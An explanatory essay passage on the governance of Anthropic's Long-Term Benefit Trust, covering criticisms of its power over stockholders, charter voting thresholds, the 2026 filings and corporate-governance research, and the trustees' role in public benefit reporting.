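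In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trustees. He added in a comment that the Trust has to be able to act against people with enormous incentives to resist, so the people who designed it could unintentionally leave it too weak in practice. He also said OpenAI's experience showed that written powers may not match real ones.

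In 2023, Anthropic justified the override by describing the Trust as an experiment that might need correcting. In its 2026 filing, it similarly said its backup plans were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." It declined to comment to Reuters on the filing. These reasons explain having an override, but not why Anthropic kept the terms private for three years.

As loops noted, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. The Trust's directors would have fallen just short of 61% even with a majority of the board. Anthropic first planned for the Trust to elect three of five directors, which is 60%, and four of seven is 57%. The September 2026 charter no longer included this rule.

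The table shows how the main criticisms and questions stand after the listing.

| Criticism or question | Position after the 2026 filings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the Trust agreement secret (Stein-Perlman, loops) | Overtaken. Anthropic published it in October |
| The size of the Trust may have been cut (Kingston) | Overtaken. It still has five seats, one of them vacant, Zinner reports |
| An unpublished voting agreement might restrict whom the Trust can appoint (loops) | Less pressing. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public, though Rijo lists a new stockholders' agreement |
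| A few large investors could override the trustees (Stein-Perlman) | Partly overtaken. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and the founders have most of it |
| The Trust has never shown that it can do something stockholders oppose (Stein-Perlman) | Still stands |

The last criticism is the hardest to answer with documents. Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita has studied a similar gap between what company leaders may do and what they actually do. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's filing and what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

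In earlier research, Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider workers, customers and communities as well as stockholders. The directors bargained for higher prices for stockholders, and often for benefits for executives, but rarely won protection for the other groups.

That finding supports Anthropic's decision to add the Trust to its public benefit corporation structure, since permission to consider the public did little by itself. Under the Trust, directors who neglect the public can lose their seats. But the trustees are in much the same position as the directors in the study, because they have a duty to consider the public and nobody who represents the public can replace or sue them.

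### What trustees tell the public

The public has no legal right to sue the trustees, but it can still put pressure on them if it knows what they are doing. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its mission at least every two years, but does not require anyone outside the company to check the report. Anthropic promised in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) to report every year. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

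Anthropic assesses itself against five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. These aims are more specific than the Trust's legal purpose, so outsiders can better judge the performance of the directors the trustees chose. If the company fell behind on safety for several years while its revenue rose sharply, the trustees would have to explain why they had kept the same directors.

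The trustees have two pages at the end for their own commentary, where they can disagree with the company's assessment in a document that both Anthropic's investors and its critics will read. Criticism would be better evidence of independence than praise, because trustees who need the company's cooperation have little to gain from embarrassing it. The commentary would also be a good place to report how many times trustees stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, which they could do without revealing anything confidential about Claude.
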